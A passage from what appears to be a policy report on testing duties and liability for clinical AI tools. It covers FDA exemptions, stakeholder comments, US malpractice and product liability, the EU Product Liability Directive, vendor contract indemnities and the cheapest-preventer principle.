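The two requests conflict most over the "black box" nature of AI. The AHA argues that vendors must monitor their tools because hospitals find it hard to see flaws in models they cannot inspect. But it defends the exemption by saying that a clinician will review each recommendation. Both claims can be true of obvious errors, since a doctor does not need to understand the model to reject a drug the patient is allergic to. They are hard to reconcile when a model omits something or gradually becomes less accurate. If a hospital's data scientists would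 struggle to find such a flaw, a doctor reading one recommendation between patients is unlikely to notice it.

The exemption would also leave testing to the hospitals that the AHA wants to protect. If neither the FDA nor the vendor has to evaluate a decision-support tool, only the hospital is left to test it, and that hospital may be rural and have no data scientist. Five weeks after the letter, the FDA expanded the category by relaxing its position on single recommendations and some risk scores.

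The AHA also tells the FDA that hospitals "continually assess" the strengths and limitations of their AI models. But in its own 2024 survey, fewer than half of the independent hospitals that used predictive AI reported checking most or all of their models after deployment.

The AHA could make its requests compatible by asking for an exemption only for tools that a hospital builds for its own use. For decision support that vendors sell, it could ask Congress or the ONC to require test results and monitoring, since the FDA's authority is limited. Hospitals might then pay somewhat higher prices. The AHA may reasonably prefer tools that are cheap and quickly available, but it should then accept that its members will do more of the testing.

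### What companies asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, represents device makers, model developers and health systems, and drew on comments from all of them for its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The letter is therefore some guide to what the companies behind the models want. The Chamber supports judging risk on two scales but does not want a tool's position on them to determine its legal class or route to market. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise describe similar products differently.

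The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries. If a small change in a tool's description led to much heavier requirements, manufacturers would design their products around the boundary. The Chamber's members would prefer lighter requirements, but the warning matches how companies already respond to device rules. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that, until the FDA explains what it needs, many companies are concentrating on administrative tools and other functions that don't trigger those rules. If testing requirements for devices rise while exempt tools have none, more vendors may do the same.

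The Chamber wants manufacturers' tests before sale to show how a device performs on specified tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It objects to the word "competency" because it could imply general, human-like ability. Benchmark evidence supports the Chamber on this point. In MedHELM, the same models scored much better at communicating with patients than at administrative work, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. The FDA would already choose its tests according to a device's intended use, so the two disagree less than the Chamber's objection suggests. Neither approach deals fully with a chat tool that people keep using for new tasks.

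The Chamber also asks the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies would make useful advisers because they know how their products fail. But they also have a reason to prefer tests their products can pass, so hospitals and clinicians would need real influence over the passing scores.

Device makers have mostly asked the FDA to build on existing systems. In the 2025 consultation, Olympus wanted to use existing quality management systems, MedTech Dive reports. The device makers' trade association, AdvaMed, had argued that the FDA's existing powers before and after sale were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Under the existing system, the manufacturer tests the product and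 pays for the test. AdvaMed's position would therefore keep that duty with its members and add none for the model's developer.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) took a more mixed view in a letter that predates the discussion paper. It wanted the FDA to check first whether existing oversight was enough, but conceded that rules for physical devices would probably need meaningful changes to suit generative AI. It opposed restrictive requirements that would hinder new uses.

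### An ethicist and a patient group

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, while hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. In her experience, vendors are "not always" doing their part. She also said that academic centres such as her own scrutinise AI tools closely, but this doesn't show that a hospital with a two-person IT department does the same.

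Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even if their makers do not market them for health. Local validation cannot protect patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home, so the developer or a regulator would have to test those products. Neither Owens nor Abinader discussed payment in these remarks.

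### After the comments closed

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the FDA plans to develop policy on generative AI in medical devices. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years later. It began approving individual change control plans in 2020, before Congress had specifically authorised them.

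The same could happen with generative devices. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. The FDA has given these tools "breakthrough" status, which offers companies closer contact with the agency during development. If the agency authorises one before issuing guidance, other vendors will probably treat the evidence in that application as the standard to meet.

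## Liability, contracts and the arguments for placing the duty

An injured patient can sue while the FDA is still working out its policy. A company or hospital that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to test for its causes, even where no rule requires a test. Liability therefore matters most for the many hospital tools that are not medical devices. A company or hospital has much less reason to test if a contract has shifted the cost of an injury onto someone else.

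### Three kinds of claim in American law

Mello's training slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, describe an invented hospital that uses a sepsis tool called VitalSign. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk is 25% or higher. Before the hospital had it, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler calculator. If the nurses dropped that screening and a patient died of sepsis without an alert from VitalSign, the family could bring three kinds of claim.

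A malpractice claim would be against the nurse or doctor. The family would have to prove that the clinician gave worse care than a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this caused the death. A nurse who saw a feverish, confused patient and did nothing because the screen showed no alert would have a weak defense. The hospital usually pays for its employees' negligence, but many American doctors are not employed by the hospital where they work.

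Malpractice law compares doctors with their colleagues, which also affects how they use AI. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, reports on a 2019 article by the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues. As they described the law, a doctor who followed an AI tool's unusual advice risked liability if it was wrong, while one who gave standard treatment instead was fairly safe even if the advice was right. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) adds that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could also be at fault for ignoring it.

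In many states the family could also sue the hospital for its own carelessness in choosing and supervising the tool. Their lawyer would ask whether the hospital had tested VitalSign on its own patients and why it let the nurses stop screening. The American Hospital Association's survey could help the family. If 71% of hospitals that use predictive AI say they test most of it for accuracy, a hospital that tested nothing will struggle to argue that its conduct was normal.

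Testing also carries a legal risk, because a hospital that measures a high error rate and keeps using the tool has created evidence that could be used against it. Some states protect internal quality reviews from disclosure in court, but the protection varies. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore hesitate to approve a test if nobody has a plan for acting on the results.

The third claim, product liability, would be against the vendor. The family would have to show that VitalSign had a defective design or came with inadequate warnings. Many states expect the claimant to describe a feasible safer design, which is hard for a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Vendors can also argue that they owed their warnings to the clinician, not the patient. A developer whose general model was inside the product would be even harder to hold liable, because the family would have to show that the fault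 lay in the model rather than in the vendor's prompt or choice of data.

### What courts have decided so far

Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), analysed 51 court cases about physical injuries involving AI or other software. The claims generally concerned defects in software for managing care or resources, doctors' use of software when making decisions, or faults in software embedded in devices. The institute concluded that developers are hard to hold liable under traditional rules because software is intangible and opaque, so patients may struggle to bring such claims, let alone win them.

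Fifty-one cases is a small sample, and given the date, hardly any can have involved general models. Court decisions leave out settlements and claims no lawyer would take, so the cases are weak evidence of how often software injures patients.

A wrongful death case that reached Alabama's supreme court involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The patient had no say in that agreement, and other vendors have an obvious reason to include the same clause in theirs.

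FDA review can also protect manufacturers. Federal law blocks most state injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, but generally not over those cleared by the 510(k) route. Medical Economics discusses *Dickson v. Dexcom*, in which a federal court in Louisiana treated a "De Novo" authorisation as blocking such claims too. If other courts agree, a vendor that submits evidence to the FDA gains some legal protection, while patients lose a way to challenge that evidence. The vendor of an exempt chart summary cannot use this defence, but it may not need to, because its licence terms and the difficulty of proving a defect also protect it.

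Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that US courts are starting to hold companies responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. He was speaking about AI in general, and medical cases may develop more slowly because a licensed professional usually stands between the software and the patient.

For now, the hospital or clinician is normally liable in most states, according to Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, who is quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). He describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading model developers over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He adds that Utah is considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

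### The American Medical Association's brief

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a liability framework that gives doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities, rather than making doctors the default payer (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Other parties control much of how a clinical AI tool is built and deployed, so in the AMA's view doctors should not have to be the safeguard against the harm it causes. According to Tanner, the association wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

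Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which are promises to cover another party's losses. A clinic that has agreed to indemnify its vendor may have to pay for a fault that only the vendor could have found.

Bettelheim and Owens report that in November the AMA went further and asked for laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA also wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for the resulting errors. In one of its examples, a product makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory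 results, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used.

The example is a good one because a doctor cannot notice a result that the screen never showed. But the legal protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. A vendor could instruct doctors to verify every statement in every draft. Almost no busy doctor would do that, so the protection would rarely apply. Lawmakers would have to define a reasonable review.

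The insurance proposal may encourage more testing than the liability shield for doctors. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often a product will cause injuries, so it would probably ask the vendor for error rates. A vendor without test results might pay more or fail to get cover. This would work only if insurers had enough claims or test results to tell safer products from riskier ones, and so far they have little of either.

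The AMA has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but its position has been consistent. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that the developer, vendor, implementer or buyer of the technology will often be the party to hold liable. The AMA had also opposed the federal rule that requires doctors to take reasonable steps against discrimination by algorithms.

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, suggested that state boards hold clinicians, rather than the makers of the AI, responsible for errors made with AI, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). It argues that AI is a tool like any other and that the professional chooses how to use it. This argument is persuasive when a doctor asks a chatbot for ideas, but less so when the hospital has built the tool into the record software. Medical Economics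 reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin described doctors as being in a "no-win" position, since they must rely on opaque tools while remaining fully accountable for outcomes.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI and cloud-based software, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

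Several of its rules deal with the problems that American claimants face:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company fails to comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.
- A company can be liable for a defect that its own later update introduces.
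- The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, which could include the developer of a general model.
- No contract term can exclude or limit a company's liability to the injured person.

Suppose a discharge tool leaves out a penicillin allergy that is in the patient's record, and the patient has a severe reaction. The patient could sue the vendor and ask for its test results. If national law allows it, the vendor could defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to show for a fault that a few hundred test cases would have revealed.

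The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, so a vendor may argue that a wrong sentence in a letter is only information. Courts will also have to decide how much safety a patient can expect from a draft that a doctor is supposed to correct.

Hospitals will mostly remain under national negligence law, because the directive covers products, not care. But a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

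### How contracts move the cost

In the United States, the contract between the vendor and the hospital often decides who ultimately pays. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other, and "supercaps", which set a higher limit for serious harms such as injury to patients.

Suppose a patient sues only the hospital and wins $2 million for an omission that the vendor's design caused. The figures in this example are invented and leave out insurance and lawyers' fees.

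| What the contract provides | Hospital bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor disclaims all liability | $2 million | Nothing |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital up to one year's fees ($200,000) | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital up to a supercap of $1.5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital without a cap | Nothing | $2 million |

Under the first contract, the vendor's only financial reason to look for the omission is its reputation, while the last contract gives it a reason to test before release. But an uncapped promise from a start-up with no insurance may be worth very little, so a hospital should ask to see the vendor's insurance policy.

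Some contracts now divide liability by the source of the error. ArentFox Schiff describes arrangements in which the vendor is responsible for the model's design and training, the hospital for deployment and oversight, and sometimes the user for what they typed. This matches the supply chain better than a single disclaimer does, but after an injury the vendor and hospital can dispute the source of the error, particularly if neither kept test records.

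Model developers' public terms shift safety testing towards whoever builds on the model. In its model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in 2025, Meta tells builders to perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API, through which programmers use its models, ruled out use in clinical practice and for anything that needs clearance as a medical device. Companies revise these terms often and may agree different ones with large customers, so a hospital should ask its vendor which terms apply to the product.

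Meta's request that others do the testing is reasonable, since Meta cannot test applications that do not exist yet, but the terms require no evidence that anyone has done it. A ban on clinical use may protect the developer in court, but it does not protect patients if their hospital uses the model anyway.

An opinion piece on the medical blog KevinMD (2026) warns vendors that clinicians who read such terms lose trust in the company. It recommends clear performance claims, a defined intended use and real indemnification, and predicts that companies offering these will do better. That may be right for a psychiatrist choosing a note-writing tool, but a hospital has less opportunity to compare alternatives when its record vendor switches on a new feature.

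### The cheapest-preventer principle

Most of these disputes depend on a principle from the economics of law, that a duty to prevent harm should fall on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and the AMA's test of who is "best positioned" is similar.

Suppose 500 hospitals use a discharge tool that never reads a separate allergy field. The fault causes five serious injuries a year, each costing $1 million. The vendor could prevent these injuries for less money than the hospitals could. Adding the field and retesting the tool would cost the vendor $200,000, while checking drafts against allergy lists would cost each hospital $20,000 a year, or $10 million a year in total.

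If the law makes the hospitals pay for the injuries, the fault may well go unrepaired. Each hospital can expect to lose an average of $10,000 a year ($5 million divided by 500), which is less than the check costs, and the vendor loses nothing. Five patients a year suffer injuries that a single $200,000 repair would have prevented. In theory the hospitals could each pay the vendor $400 toward the repair, but they would first have to discover the fault and find one another.

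For local abbreviations, the duty should instead fall on the hospitals, which can check for errors at lower cost. If it cost the vendor $10,000 to learn each hospital's shorthand, the total for 500 hospitals would be $5 million. A hospital's own clinicians could review 100 letters for wrong expansions in about eight hours, which at $120 an hour would cost roughly $1,000 per hospital, or $500,000 for all 500. Applying the principle therefore means assigning responsibility for each fault separately, and a contract that makes one party responsible for "the AI" will assign some faults to the wrong party.

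The next table applies it to each party.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Cost of preventing harm | Incentive today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model and when it will change | Model versions and notice of updates | Low per hospital for general faults | Weak; far from the patient |
| Vendor | Prompt, data fields and complaints from all customers | Design and release of the product | Low per hospital for shared faults, high for local ones | Depends on the contract |
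| Hospital | Patients, shorthand and staff habits | Whether and where staff use the tool | Low for local faults, high for rare ones | Strong; usually pays |
| Clinician | The patient in front of them | Signature on the draft | A few minutes on every draft | Strong, but little time |
| Regulator | What companies file and others report | Sale of devices | High, but spread over many products | Political blame, not damages |

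The companies have most of the knowledge and control, while the hospital and the clinician have the financial incentive. The principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply has limits, because courts rarely know what each precaution would have cost, and that party may have no money to compensate anyone.

### The model developer

A developer can correct a fault once for everyone who uses its model. If the dosing errors in Duke's Scout came from a weakness in the underlying model, every vendor using that model has the same problem and must discover it and write its own workaround. The developer could fix the weakness in the next version, and only the developer knows in advance when that version will arrive.

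Developers can fairly answer that they do not know what vendors will do with their models, and that a steelmaker is not expected to test scalpels. If a developer were liable for every discharge letter its model helps write, it might enforce its ban on clinical use, and hospitals would lose useful tools.

The duty could, however, be limited to testing for common medical faults, publishing the results and warning customers before an update, none of which requires knowledge of a particular ward. The threat to leave the market is also less convincing from a company like OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, because Meta cannot recall a copy that a hospital has downloaded or find out what the hospital uses it for.

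### The vendor

The vendor chooses the model, writes the prompt and charges the hospital. In Groningen, only Epic could have fixed an omission caused by its choice of data. A vendor can also spread the cost of one good test over all its customers, and it hears about failures from all of them.

This arrangement would hurt small companies most. A damages award that would barely affect Microsoft or Epic could bankrupt a start-up. Hospitals might then be left with only a few suppliers, which would charge more and have less reason to improve.

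Insurance and supercaps would help, but some small vendors would probably still leave the market. The alternative, though, is for patients to bear a risk they never agreed to so that a company can afford to compete. If a vendor cannot afford to test a tool for serious errors, it could start with a tool whose errors do less damage.

### The hospital

Patients have no relationship with the companies behind a hospital's software, but they can identify the hospital and sue it, and it is usually insured. The hospital is also the last organisation that can decide not to use a tool. If it has to pay for injuries, it has a strong reason to demand test results and better contract terms from its vendors.

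That reasoning assumes bargaining power, which a 25-bed rural hospital does not have against the company that runs its records system. It also assumes the hospital can detect the fault. In the allergy example, hospitals paid for every injury and still had no financial reason to check.

Even a hospital with no bargaining power can leave an optional feature switched off, and only the hospital can test how the model handles its own shorthand and its staff's habits. Holding it liable for failures in these areas would encourage work that no vendor can do. Making it liable for rare faults in the product mostly moves money from the hospital to the patient. That compensation matters, but it will not lead the hospital to run tests it cannot afford.

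### The regulator and the Ada Lovelace proposal

Liability works only if somebody sues, and patients often don't know that AI was involved in their care. A regulator can require tests before anyone is hurt, without relying on patients to discover what went wrong.

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, set out the most ambitious plan of this kind for general models. The institute's researchers drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine what regulators could learn from the FDA. They judged general models to be at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices, and more novel. Under their proposal, a model would need approval before release, with the developer carrying the burden of proof and outside auditors checking its evidence. For high-risk uses, the finished application would also need approval.

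The institute itself acknowledged three problems. High compliance costs could favour the largest companies. The FDA judges a device for a narrow purpose, which general models lack. Regulators also tend to depend on industry for expertise in new fields. The institute's answers included lighter requirements for small companies, stronger monitoring after release, independent experts and mandatory industry fees.

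These answers address the money better than the missing purpose. A model could do very well at the first gate and still produce discharge letters that omit allergies because the vendor left out that field. The second gate is the useful half of the proposal for hospitals. Device law already provides a second gate, but only for some products.

The institute was not writing specifically about medicine, and neither the EU nor California has since required general models to get approval before release. The institute also recommended that the law distribute liability proportionately along the supply chain. The EU's new directive partly does this by allowing claims against component makers.

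### When everyone is responsible

If the duty is divided, nobody may carry it out. According to a February opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), the model generates the reasoning in a note, the vendor disclaims responsibility, the clinician signs the note and the health system deploys the tool. The piece also says that most vendors assign ownership of the output to the user, so a clinician can own text that no human wrote.

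Sharing responsibility for testing can make care safer if each party does its own check. If three independent checks each catch 70% of errors, fewer than 3% get through. But if each party relaxes because the other two are also checking, and catches only 20%, more than half get through, even though the written division of duties is the same.

The usual remedy is to assign specific tests to each party instead of sharing responsibility in general. A contract could require the vendor to measure omissions before each release, the hospital to review 100 letters for wrong abbreviations, and each to send the other its results by a fixed date. The indemnities could follow the same list, so that a party that skipped a test would pay for the errors the test would have found.

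Some injuries will still have two causes. For example, the vendor may have ignored a separate allergy field that the hospital had set up in an unusual way. Under the EU's directive, companies liable for the same damage each owe the patient the full amount and can settle their shares among themselves. Many American states have restricted that rule, so a patient there may have to prove each party's share and can lose part of the award if one party cannot pay.
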